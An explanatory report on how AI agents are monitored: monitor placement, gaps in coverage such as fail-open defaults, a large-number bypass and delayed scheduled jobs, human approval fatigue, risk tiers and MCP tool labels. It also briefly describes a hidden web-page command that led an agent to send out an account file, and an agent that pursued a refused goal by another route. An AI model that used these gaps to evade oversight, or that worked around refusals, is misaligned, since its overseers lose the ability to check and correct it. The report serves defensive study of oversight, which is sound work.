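# Checking every action or only the risky ones: external monitoring of AI agents

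## What does an external monitor of an AI agent see?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act, for example by running code, sending messages or changing records. It chooses each step itself instead of following a fixed script. In external monitoring, a person or separate software watches those steps and can block, question or record them. The monitor can check every step equally closely, or it can focus mostly on the steps that could do damage.

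Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing date test in a billing program, push the fix to a new branch for review, and clear last month's test files out of cloud storage. The agent takes ten actions: it reads four files, edits two, runs the tests twice, pushes the change to the shared repository (the firm's common copy of the code), and deletes a batch of cloud files. An *action* is one tool call together with its arguments, which tell the tool what to work on. For the deletion, the arguments are a pattern that picks out the files to delete. The *external monitor* is the person or system that watches these actions from outside the agent. Under *uniform oversight*, all ten get the same check, whatever their likely consequences. Under *action-level oversight*, the strength of the check depends on each action's judged risk, so the file reads might pass freely while the push and the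 deletion get a close look.

The text of the delete command is not enough to decide whether to stop it. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) gives nearly the same example: deleting database records seems dangerous in isolation, but it may be exactly what the user wanted if they asked the agent to "clean up my test data". Actions that are allowed individually can also be harmful in sequence. An agent that reads a customer table and then sends an email may leak the table. A monitor therefore needs *context*, meaning whatever it has beyond the action's own text: the request, the organization's rules, the state of the system and the earlier steps. How much context it gets depends first on where it is placed.

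### Four places to stand

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness, tools and an environment, and treats each as a possible point of oversight. The harness is the software around the model that holds the instructions and guardrails and turns the model's output into tool calls.

A monitor inside the agent's product works in or beside the harness, as the automated reviewers in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex do. This is the best position for understanding the task, because the monitor can see the request, the arguments and the session so far. But *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and by its analysis a permission check in the harness covers five. The paths it misses include programs that keep running after the tool call has ended and jobs that the agent hands to the system's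 scheduler. Even on a path it covers, the check can be coarse. The monitor makes one decision about the command that starts the billing tests, and that decision also covers whatever the test code then opens or overwrites.

A proxy stands between the agent and its tools and passes messages between them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard, makes this practical by giving tool calls a common format. According to the MCP documentation, a host (the agent's product) runs a separate client for each server, and each server offers tools, such as functions to list or delete cloud files. The full conversation stays with the host, and servers receive only the information they need. A proxy in the server's place therefore sees the tool's name, the arguments and the result, but not the programmer's request unless the product sends it, which Errico recommends doing at the start of the session.

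*GatewayBench* (2026) compares seven such proxies, including Amazon's AgentCore. *Mandato* (2026) describes a strict design in which the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy, so the agent cannot reach them any other way. The proxy holds any call that needs a person's confirmation until the person answers. The guarantee covers only those servers, so if the agent in the example pushes its change with a shell command, the push does not pass through the proxy.

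The company that serves the model has a third view, of the text that goes into the model and the tool calls that come out. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that whoever runs an agent for users can in principle see all its inputs and outputs (though privacy may be a reason not to collect them), while the provider of one tool sees only the traffic to that tool. In practice, the model provider sees many agents but little of what each one does. When Anthropic studied agents on its public interface, to which thousands of customers connect their own software, it examined tool calls individually and could not reconstruct longer sequences. It could link requests across sessions in Claude Code, its own product. A tool call is also only a proposed action, and the provider can see whether the customer's software carried it out only if the result comes back to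 the model.

The last place to monitor an agent is the operating system or the network. Programs open files and make connections through the kernel, the core of the operating system, and on Linux a facility called eBPF lets small monitoring programs run inside it. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules at this level and can track commands that launch other programs, which a check at the tool call can miss. However, a kernel event shows that a process opened a file, but not why, or which tool call or session caused it, and it arrives mixed with events from unrelated programs. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) observe in *AgentSight* that, at this level, an agent writing a data analysis script looks the same as a hijacked agent writing a malicious one.

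One monitoring tool reads both the decrypted text passing between an agent and its model and the events in the kernel, then matches them by process ancestry, timing and shared details such as file names. In one test, a project's instructions led an agent to a web page with a hidden command to send the machine's account file to an outside server. The tool linked the steps from the first page visit to the transmission, and a second AI model read the trace and flagged an attack. Across three programming tasks, the tool increased running time by an average of 2.9%.

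That kind of matching fails when an action is delayed. In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) have an agent write a malicious scheduled job, which the system's own scheduler runs an hour later, outside the agent's family of processes. Their tool attaches a label to the file, so the later run can be traced to the exchange that produced the file. They demonstrate this on two cases and have not measured how often the labels make wrong links. They also describe the basic difficulty, which is that whether writing to the scheduler's file is benign or malicious depends on the request behind it.

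The table sets the four positions side by side.

| | Inside the product | Proxy between agent and tools | Model provider's interface | Operating system or network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's request | Yes | Only if the product passes it on | Yes, as part of the model's input | No, unless it also reads the model's traffic |
| Action's arguments | Yes | Yes, for calls that go through it | Yes, as proposed | Only the resulting files, processes and addresses |
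| Tool outputs | Yes | Yes, for the same calls | Once the product returns them to the model | Traces only |
| State of the system | What the agent has looked up | What tool results happen to contain | What the model's input happens to contain | Yes, for the machine or network it watches |
| Earlier steps | Yes | Earlier calls through the proxy | Hard to link across requests | Earlier events, without the task they belong to |
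| Organization's rules | If someone supplies them | If someone supplies them | If the model's instructions include them | If someone can express them as files, processes and addresses |

Adding monitors improves coverage only when they work at different levels. Toyoda and colleagues tested several arrangements of monitors on the same 15 actions, seven of which were tool calls. With a harness check and a proxy together, all seven tool calls were checked, but the other eight actions, such as file writes and direct connections, took effect unchecked. With ActPlane in the kernel, seven of those eight were checked and none of the tool calls were. Combining the two arrangements would have left only one network message unchecked. "Checked" here means only that the action reached a monitor. The study did not test whether the monitor then decided correctly.

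Missing context can also disable a rule without anyone noticing. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested one policy behind four monitors in the author's own system. When a monitor could carry the details of a case, its answer matched the baseline in all 1,865 comparisons. But a rule about where a call may go needs a destination, and when a call arrived without one, the policy marked the rule as not applicable and allowed the call. A company could therefore write a list of permitted destinations but have no control over where calls go, because its MCP proxy wasn't set up to report destinations.

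Much of this evidence comes from coding agents on machines the operator controls. When an outside vendor hosts the agent, the customer may not control the network, the code, or the machine, and Errico concludes that monitoring then depends on the vendor's cooperation.

### Gates, records and sandboxes

A gate allows or blocks an action before it runs, while a record lets someone review what happened afterwards. Chan and colleagues compare the gate to a messaging service's filter, which deletes a harmful message immediately, and the record to the service's stored chat logs. A service can filter messages without keeping logs, which matters to business customers who do not want their text stored.

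A gate requires an immediate decision, so Chan and colleagues think it works best for clear rules, such as limits on tools, caps on usage or bans on leaking sensitive data. Records can expose harm that shows only across many actions, such as bias in an agent's hiring over several years. In the cloud files example, a record would show what the agent deleted but would not restore it.

A gate can end up recording actions without blocking any, sometimes by accident. In Shaw's system, an operator can set a policy to "observe", so that it judges and logs each action but lets all of them proceed. Operators also choose whether the gate will *fail closed* and refuse an action when no verdict arrives, or *fail open* and let it continue. Shaw found that any whole number of 2<sup>53</sup> (about nine quadrillion) or more in an action's arguments made one of the four monitors skip the policy. In sessions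 set to fail open, which was the default, the monitor did not stop the action and only added one to a counter of gaps in the evidence. Speed was less of a problem, since the median decision took between 39.5 and 91.8 milliseconds on a laptop, depending on the monitor's position.

A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment that limits which files, networks and systems an action can reach, without evaluating whether the action should happen. If the agent's environment holds no credentials for cloud storage, the deletion fails even if the programmer wanted it. Toyoda and colleagues count such cases separately, as "prevented" rather than "checked". Otherwise, the monitor would be credited with stopping actions that the sandbox stopped, and would look more effective than it is.

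### Two ways to be wrong

Suppose the monitor should stop two of the ten actions. The agent pushes to the main branch although the programmer asked for a new branch, and it tries to delete files using a pattern that also matches last year's invoices. Both actions fall outside the agent's *authorization scope*, the set of things the user or organization has permitted it to affect. The monitor stops the deletion, lets the push through, and stops one harmless test run.

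The monitor's *miss rate* is the share of unacceptable actions it allowed, which is one of two, or 50%. Its *false-block rate* is the share of acceptable actions it stopped, which is one of eight, or 12.5%.

A monitor can get a false-block rate of zero by allowing every action, or a miss rate of zero by blocking every action, so a perfect score on either measure does not show that the monitor works well. Overall accuracy does not help much, because a monitor that allowed all ten actions in the example would get eight decisions right, the same number as the example's monitor.

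The two rates together don't show what share of the stopped actions are bad, because that also depends on how common bad actions are. If only ten of 10,000 actions deserve stopping and the rates stay the same, the monitor stops five bad actions and about 1,249 good ones, so a person who reviews the stopped actions finds a real problem roughly once in 250. The rates also don't measure damage. The programmer can undo the push in a minute, but the firm can't recover the invoices if it has no backup.

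### Origins of the idea

AI governance researchers proposed this kind of monitoring when agents still struggled with simple tasks. Chan and colleagues (2024), several of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), proposed three measures: identifiers that show when an agent is involved in an interaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They suggested that real-time monitoring could flag transactions above a certain amount, heavy use of computing power or the launch of many sub-agents, and could pause the activity until the company running the agent had verified the user's explicit approval. Their model was banks, which suspend an account when they suspect fraud. In a summary for GovAI, Chan added that such monitoring works best when the overseer can assess a flagged action quickly. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) noted that developers can design agents to record their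 activities automatically and in detail, but also that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

Anthropic lets users of its Claude apps mark actions as always allowed, needing approval or blocked. For example, a user can let an agent read a calendar freely but require it to ask before sending an invitation.

A spending limit is easy to oversee at the level of individual actions because the amount is in the action's arguments, where any monitor that receives the action can read it. A command to delete cloud files contains no such number, so one dispute is whether a monitor outside the agent can tell a dangerous deletion from a routine one using the context it receives. Any monitor that sorts actions will also sometimes let through one that a uniform check might have caught, and the second dispute is whether the attention saved justifies those misses.

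## What happens when a person must approve every action?

Whether targeted checking is worthwhile despite the actions it misses depends partly on how much a uniform check catches in practice. The most familiar uniform check is approval by a person. Before each action, the product shows the user an *approval prompt*, a request to allow or refuse that action, and the agent waits for the answer. The programmer with the billing program would see ten prompts, two of which matter.

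Claude Code worked this way by default until August 2026. Anthropic then began switching its individual and team plans to an automated reviewer, an AI model separate from the agent that allows or blocks each proposed action. Anthropic defended the change with a large test of how well people review such actions.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the results of a coding study with 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so approving it did no harm.

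The testers stopped the dangerous command 143 times (13.6%), while the automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two caught, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
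| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

On these numbers, having a person check whatever the automated reviewer allows would have caught only six more commands, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' errors were unrelated to the reviewer's, the testers should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the reviewer missed. The same commands therefore seem to have been hard for both.

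About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's rate stayed flat. Security researchers call this decline in attention *approval fatigue*. But each tester saw only one planted command, so these are different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. Fatigue also can't be the whole explanation, because about 83% of the early group failed to block the command.

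The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own projects at stake, so they were probably less careful than a programmer would be with the firm's invoices. But the task should have been easier in other ways, because the testers were professionals who knew they were being evaluated, and the command was plainly dangerous, whereas a real agent's mistakes often look routine.

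The study also measured only misses. Anthropic reports no false-block rate for either side, so we can't tell from the 89% how many harmless commands the automated reviewer would have stopped. Anthropic also paid for the study and sells the product. Even a good deal of bias would not close a gap this wide, but there is little reason to expect exactly 13.6% elsewhere.

### Reading a 97% approval rate

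In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic thinks a rate that high suggests that many of them click by reflex. That may be true, but the rate alone isn't enough to show it. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 prompts, ten of them for actions that someone should stop. One programmer reads every prompt and refuses those ten, plus 20 harmless ones out of caution. Another refuses 30 at random. Both approve 97% of the prompts, but the first misses none of the ten bad actions, while the second misses 97% of them on average.

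When most actions are safe, a good reviewer approves nearly everything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that the automated reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, which judges only actions that would reach outside the sandbox, approves around 99% of them. That is higher than the human approval rate in Claude Code, and boredom can't explain it, so a high approval rate alone doesn't show that a human reviewer has stopped paying attention.

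Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans for whole tasks, compared with 3% of prompts for single actions. These users don't agree to everything, but the gap doesn't necessarily mean they take more care over each step of a plan, because a plan bundles many decisions. If a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each step, independently of the others, a 16-step plan would draw at least one objection 39% of the time (1 − 0.97<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.39). Users may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, even if they see no danger in it.

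*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had submitted to open-source projects. Across 11,429 reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of each person's reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Over roughly the same months, the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell, and the agents' changes did not get smaller.

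Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, but they did not measure the code's quality, and the agents received updates during the period. The drop in comments is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who find fewer faults write fewer comments. However, a person's experience predicted approval much better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against the idea that the code simply improved.

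### Getting rid of the prompts

How people avoid prompts is easier to interpret than how they answer them. In Claude Code, users can write allow-rules that let matching commands run without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written one for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed every shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python. Allowing an interpreter is hardly narrower than allowing every shell command, because a Python program can also delete files or send them elsewhere. 62% of users had either turned permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

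Codex users avoided careful review in the same ways. Trębacz and colleagues describe people switching to Full Access mode, in which the sandbox no longer blocks anything, and approving commands they did not fully understand. Among OpenAI staff, "a sizable minority" allowed every command beginning with *python*. One settings file always allowed a command that launches a second copy of Codex with its safeguards off.

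A product can require approval for every action and still leave many actions unchecked. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of agents damaging files, and failures of user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had approved everything in advance. In 31, the prompt gave too little information (some reports involve both problems). For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine whatever code the file contains. Accident reports don't show how often prompts fail, because nobody files a report when a prompt works.

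For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners about permission requests in 18 interviews and a survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered the survey's questions on permissions, 47.7% believed they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them, and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and people probably understate this. One interviewee felt that prompts defeated the point of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

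Some products learn a user's preferences from past approvals, but Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline. A product that turned those approvals into a standing rule would keep allowing actions that the user had approved without paying much attention.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for harm in real work by having an AI model grade sessions from May and June 2026. Anthropic's safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and all came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. The model scored each session from 0 to 10 on severity and, separately, on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 meant irreversible harm to the whole company.

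Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

Both percentages are shares of *flagged* sessions, so they depend on what else the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode has the same number of sessions, 60 of which contain serious harm, and the systems flag all 60. If they flag 950 manual sessions in total and 2,500 automated ones, the rates are 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes are equally safe. This could happen if sessions with the automated reviewer run longer and set off more false alarms. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode.

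Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends personal review for high-stakes work on production systems, so the manual sessions may have had access to more production databases. Some of the harm in those sessions may also have come from commands that ran without a prompt under a broad allow-rule (the automated mode suspends such rules). The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment with testers, but the comparison can't separate the effect of careless approval from these other causes, and it doesn't measure the rate of harm across all sessions.

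### Why attention fails

Hospitals and clinics have had a similar problem for longer. Electronic health records show clinicians drug warnings and reminders about recommended care, and clinicians override between 49% and 96% of such alerts. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested two explanations that call for different remedies. Clinicians might get too many alerts and have too little time to pick out the useful ones, or they might become desensitized to an alert by seeing it repeatedly.

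The data covered 112 primary care clinicians and more than 1.2 million reminders. For each additional reminder per patient visit, a clinician's likelihood of accepting reminders fell by 30%. It fell by a further 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. But when Ancker and colleagues followed six newly introduced reminders, acceptance did not decline over time. That favors overload as the explanation, and it suggests that cutting the number of reminders, especially repeats, would help more than redesigning them. The data are observational, though, and ignoring a vaccine reminder differs from approving an agent's command.

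The rarity of bad commands might explain why Anthropic's testers did so badly early in their sessions, which overload does not explain. People who search images for a target miss it more often when it appears in 1% of trials than in 50%, which is a worry for baggage screening and radiology. Early work explained this as a shift toward answering "absent" whenever in doubt. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage from the task when there is seldom anything to find. Reading commands differs from searching images, but a tester with one bad command among dozens of good ones is in much the same position.

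Delegating a task may also make people less watchful. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had secretly compromised. In one scenario, a note hidden in a résumé biased the agent's recommendation. Only 8.6% of participants noticed an attack, and technical experts did worse than others in some scenarios. Li and colleagues suggest that people who have handed over a task stop asking whether the work is safe and instead ask whether it is finished. The participants were not answering approval prompts, so the result concerns trust in an agent's work generally, but it suggests that replacing ordinary users with experts would not be enough.

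### From approving to interrupting

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one at a time and interrupt the agent more. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions they do so over 40% of the time. Users with around ten sessions interrupt the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users interrupt it in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's message and the agent's next stop.

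Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Part of the change follows from the approval process itself, because someone who approves each step can refuse a bad one at the prompt and has little need to interrupt. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks that need more correction. And since manual approval was the default at the time, some of the change may reflect people adjusting the product to their preferences.

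The reasons people interrupt an agent matter more than how often they do it. When Anthropic had its model sort a large sample of interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Preventing damage was not among the leading reasons. The figures show that experienced users are still watching, but are little help in judging whether those users would catch a dangerous command.

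An interruption also has to come in time. A programmer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong part of the billing program can stop it before much is lost. But if the agent runs a command that deletes last year's invoices, the command may finish before anyone has read it.

Anthropic concludes that rules requiring a human to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It bases this conclusion on software work, where people can test and compare results before releasing them. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's output may require much of the expertise needed to produce it, so Anthropic expects the shift from approving each action to monitoring the agent to happen more slowly or take another form.

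### Approving the plan instead

Another way to ask fewer questions is to ask about the whole task at once. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the agent sets out what it intends to do, and the user can edit the plan before approving it and can still intervene later. Anthropic introduced it because users tuned out repeated prompts, and says that users most want to exercise judgment over the overall strategy. Other products ask for approval at more than one stage. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes how the coding agent Devin asks the user to approve the plan and then the finished code change.

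In the billing example, the programmer would have a good chance to object to a plan that read "push the fix to the main branch". A plan that read "delete last month's test files" would look right, because the fault is in the pattern that selects the files, which the agent writes only when it reaches that step. Plan approval can therefore catch a wrong intention but miss a mistake in carrying it out. It also can't cover instructions that the agent picks up later from a malicious web page.

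When a person must approve each step, refusing a command blocks that command, but the agent may still pursue the same goal another way. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed refused several requests from Codex while debugging, and the agent carried on by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the limits the refusals were meant to enforce.

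Checkpoints can also fall in the middle of a task. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares confirmation at selected intermediate points with confirmation only at the end, using simulated shopping, image editing and a cooking game. The agent made errors modeled on real ones, such as failing to replace an out-of-stock item. According to Salerno and colleagues, the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks because an early error could otherwise spread through the later steps and force a restart. The study was about efficiency and user experience, so it doesn't show where checks prevent harm.

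### Short sessions and high stakes

People can do much better than 13.6%. In Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, participants had to approve each of 18 everyday actions, and they blocked about 60% of the ones that went beyond the assigned task.

What the approval prompt shows also makes a large difference. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests. Volunteers who saw only a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Those who also saw the exact arguments approved 43.3%, and those who saw the user's original instructions and a log of the earlier steps as well approved 32.5%. A fourth group saw the same facts as the third, organized around the action's combined effect, and approved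 24.2%, though the difference between those last two groups could be due to chance.

Along with that extra care, the false-block rate rose from 8.3% with the plainest prompt to 14.2% with the fullest, and the median decision time rose from 16 seconds to 33. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of Codex at work in which 720 of 10,000 actions reached beyond the sandbox. At 33 seconds each, a person would need about six and a half hours to review those 720 actions and about 92 hours to review all 10,000. No one is likely to stay attentive for that long.

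The volunteers also had advantages that a working programmer lacks. Reviewing was their only task, the session lasted about 20 minutes, and half the requests were unsafe. Even with the best prompt, they approved roughly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

Human approval is still useful where decisions are few and the stakes are obvious. In the same announcement that made the automated reviewer the default, Anthropic still recommends that users personally review the agent's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 98.1% were more willing to grant permission for read-only access.

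## How far can actions be sorted by kind alone?

People already treat some kinds of action as safer than others. A product can make this a fixed rule by assigning each kind of action to a *risk tier*, a class of actions that are all treated the same way. For example, an agent might be free to read data but need a person's approval to make payments.

Sorting actions by kind is the simplest form of targeted checking. The monitor only has to know which tool the agent is calling and look it up in a table. The check is almost instant, gives the same answer every time, and follows a policy short enough for an auditor to read. Malicious text on a web page can't change the table, though it can mislead an AI reviewer. But the table treats two actions of the same kind alike even when only one is dangerous.

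### Stakes, reversibility and tiers

*Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, published in 2025 by the nonprofit Partnership on AI, sets out three factors that determine how closely an agent needs watching. *Stakes* are how serious the consequences of a failure could be. Access to personal or financial data counts as high-stakes, and scheduling or summarizing as low-stakes. *Reversibility* is how easily someone can correct the failure. Payments, deletions and sent messages count as irreversible, while work in a test environment is reversible. *Affordances* are what the agent's design lets it do, such as choosing and combining its own tools or keeping a memory between sessions. Because affordances belong to the agent as a whole, they affect how much monitoring it needs but can't be used to distinguish one of its actions from another.

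*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud computing business AWS, sorts individual actions into three tiers by much the same qualities, impact and reversibility. *Autonomous* actions are low-risk and reversible, and run freely. *Notify* actions carry medium risk, and run while an operator is told about them. *Approve* actions are high-risk or irreversible, and wait for a person to approve them. AWS recommends enforcing the tiers at the gateway between the agent and its tools, before the action can run.

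The table applies these ideas to six actions, most of them from the billing example. Neither organization rates these actions, so the placements are an interpretation of their definitions.

| Action | Stakes | Can someone undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a source file | Low | Nothing to undo | Autonomous |
| Edit that file in the programmer's own copy | Low | Yes, from the version history | Autonomous |
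| Push the fix to a new branch | Medium | Usually | Notify |
| Look up a customer's bank details | High | Nothing to undo, but nobody can unsee them | Autonomous as a read, approve by its stakes |
| Email a customer about a billing error | Medium | No | Approve |
| Delete last month's test files | Low if the pattern is right, high if it also matches invoices | Only with a backup | Approve |

The schemes disagree about where to place the bank details. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives a baseline in which every read-only operation runs without approval, whereas Partnership on AI counts access to such data as high-stakes. The deletion falls in the approve tier whether its pattern matches only test files or also last year's invoices, so a person has to review every deletion to catch the rare bad one.

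AWS argues against uniform oversight in both documents, saying it slows routine work and produces rubber-stamp approvals. But the guidance on tiers lets low-risk, reversible actions run freely, while the guidance on critical decisions calls for one reviewer's approval even for low-risk writes. A coding agent edits files all day, so a firm that followed the stricter guidance literally would bring back many of the approval prompts it had adopted tiers to avoid.

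AWS also wants fixed rules, not an AI model, to determine an action's final tier, because a model exposed to the same untrusted text as the request could be manipulated into marking a dangerous request as low-risk. The rules may use the request's timing, its source and how often similar requests arrive, which goes a little beyond sorting by kind.

### Risk in 998,481 tool calls

Tiers save attention only if few actions land in the strictest one. Anthropic's study of agents on its public interface gives a rough idea of how many do. The researchers drew 998,481 tool calls at random and had Claude, Anthropic's own model, score the risk of each from 1 (no consequences if something went wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm). Claude used its general judgment instead of fixed criteria for each level, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them.

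Only 0.8% of the calls, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, a person asked to approve only irreversible actions would get fewer than one prompt per 100 actions.

The 0.8% figure is a share of calls, and tasks contain many calls. If each call had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, independently of the others, a task of 50 calls would include at least one irreversible action about a third of the time (1 − 0.992<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.33). Sampling by call also gives extra weight to long programming jobs with many file edits, which probably lowers the figure. An agent that answers customers' emails would have a much higher share of irreversible calls.

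Claude also saw the instructions and the conversation leading up to each call, so a table of tool names might not pick out the same 8,000 calls that make up the 0.8%. The average scores for groups of similar actions suggest that such a table would also rank risks differently. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading scored 2.2. Sorted by kind, the retrieval is a read and the trade is a financial transaction, so the AWS baseline would let the retrieval run and hold the trade for approval, even though the retrieval scored as riskier.

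The trades may have scored low because some were simulated, though Anthropic couldn't confirm this. It believes many of the apparent data thefts in the sample were security tests. Claude scored calls one at a time, so two actions that together leaked data could each get a modest score. The researchers couldn't read the underlying data for privacy reasons, so the results depend heavily on Claude's judgment. They checked that judgment against internal data where they could.

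### What a tool's label promises

A company that builds its own tools can fill in the table of tiers by hand, but a user who connects an agent to servers written by strangers needs another source of information. In MCP, each server supplies a list of its tools when a product or proxy connects. Each entry has a name, an input schema that sets out the arguments the tool accepts, and usually a description in ordinary language. The cloud storage server might list a tool called `delete_files`, described as deleting all files that match a pattern, with one text argument for the pattern. A proxy can read this list before the agent acts, assign each tool to a tier once, and look up that tier on every later call.

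The server can also attach labels to tools. A *read-only* label means that the tool does not modify its environment. A *destructive* label matters only for tools that make changes, and distinguishes those that may delete or overwrite something from those that only add. A March 2026 post by the Model Context Protocol (2026) project describes the defaults as deliberately cautious. A product should assume that an unlabeled tool can make changes, may delete or overwrite something, and interacts with outside systems.

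The protocol does not enforce the labels, so a server can label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes files. The specification therefore calls the labels hints and requires products to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. According to the project, most products trust any server the user has installed. Even an accurate label describes only one tool at a time. The project's example is a tool for searching email, whose danger depends on whether the agent also has a tool that can send the results to an outsider.

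Many tools have no labels. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, queried the remote servers in the official MCP registry and collected 98,291 tools, of which 26% had no labels. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and labeled all of them; without that publisher, the unlabeled share is 47%. Servers marked only 3.1% of the tools as destructive, not counting read-only tools, for which that label has no meaning. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) reports that 58.8% of tools had no labels in a smaller random sample, in which 72 servers labeled all their tools and 122 labeled none.

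Most agent products ignore the label that marks a tool as destructive. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced the source code of 41 open-source agent products and developer kits. In 39 of them, the label made no difference to whether the user was asked to confirm an action. The servers that provide the tools rarely make up for this, since an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no confirmation step of their own.

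Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if products followed the cautious default and prompted for every tool without a read-only or non-destructive label. They paired 25 applications with a sample of tools. Among pairs with a destructive tool, the share in which the tool could run without approval would fall from 60.7% to 5.4%. Most of the remaining 5.4% involve destructive tools that their servers had wrongly labeled as safe. Unnecessary prompts would also become much more common. Among pairs with a tool that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. These figures count each pair once, however often people use the tool, so they don't show how many prompts a user would get in a day.

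Some tool descriptions are wrong too, so a monitor that reads them instead of the labels can still be misled. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, built an AI-based checker that compares each tool's description with its code. Of 19,200 tools, 9.93% had a mismatch and another 11.3% had no description. The most common mismatch was a tool that did less than its description claimed, which often matters little for risk. But one such tool's description said the user would confirm each order on an exchange, and its code submitted the order directly. In about a quarter of the mismatches, or roughly 2.5% of all the tools, the main problem was a side effect that the description left out. Another tool was described as converting a local PDF file, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service.

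### A sorter that reads descriptions

Yan built and tested a proxy that sorts tools using their names, descriptions and input schemas. An AI model gives each tool one or more action labels, such as read, send, spend or delete. It also labels how sensitive the data is and whether the effects reach other people, money or the physical world. The proxy stores these labels and applies the user's rules whenever the agent calls the tool. If several rules match, the proxy applies the strictest one.

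Three people labeled 120 tools by hand. Yan used 20 of them to refine the sorter's instructions and tested it on the other 100. The sorter's action labels matched the human ones exactly for 69% of those 100 tools, and it got the main action right for 90%. On all 120 tools, keyword matching, which looks for words such as "delete", got the main action right for 78% but matched exactly for only 43%. A fixed list of words, the sort of rule AWS prefers, can therefore often find a tool's main purpose, but it does much worse on secondary effects.

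Some errors only cause an extra prompt, while others let a forbidden action run. To measure them separately, Yan simulated a rule that banned each category of action in turn. The sorter failed to stop 14% of the tools in the banned category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. When the proxy referred uncertain cases to the user, the share of banned tools that could run without review fell to 11%, and unnecessary prompts rose to 7%.

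Referring uncertain cases helped so little because the sorter's confidence fell below the threshold for only three of the 120 tools. Yet when Yan had the sorter classify ten difficult tools ten times each, five of them got different action labels on different runs, while ten clear tools got the same labels every time.

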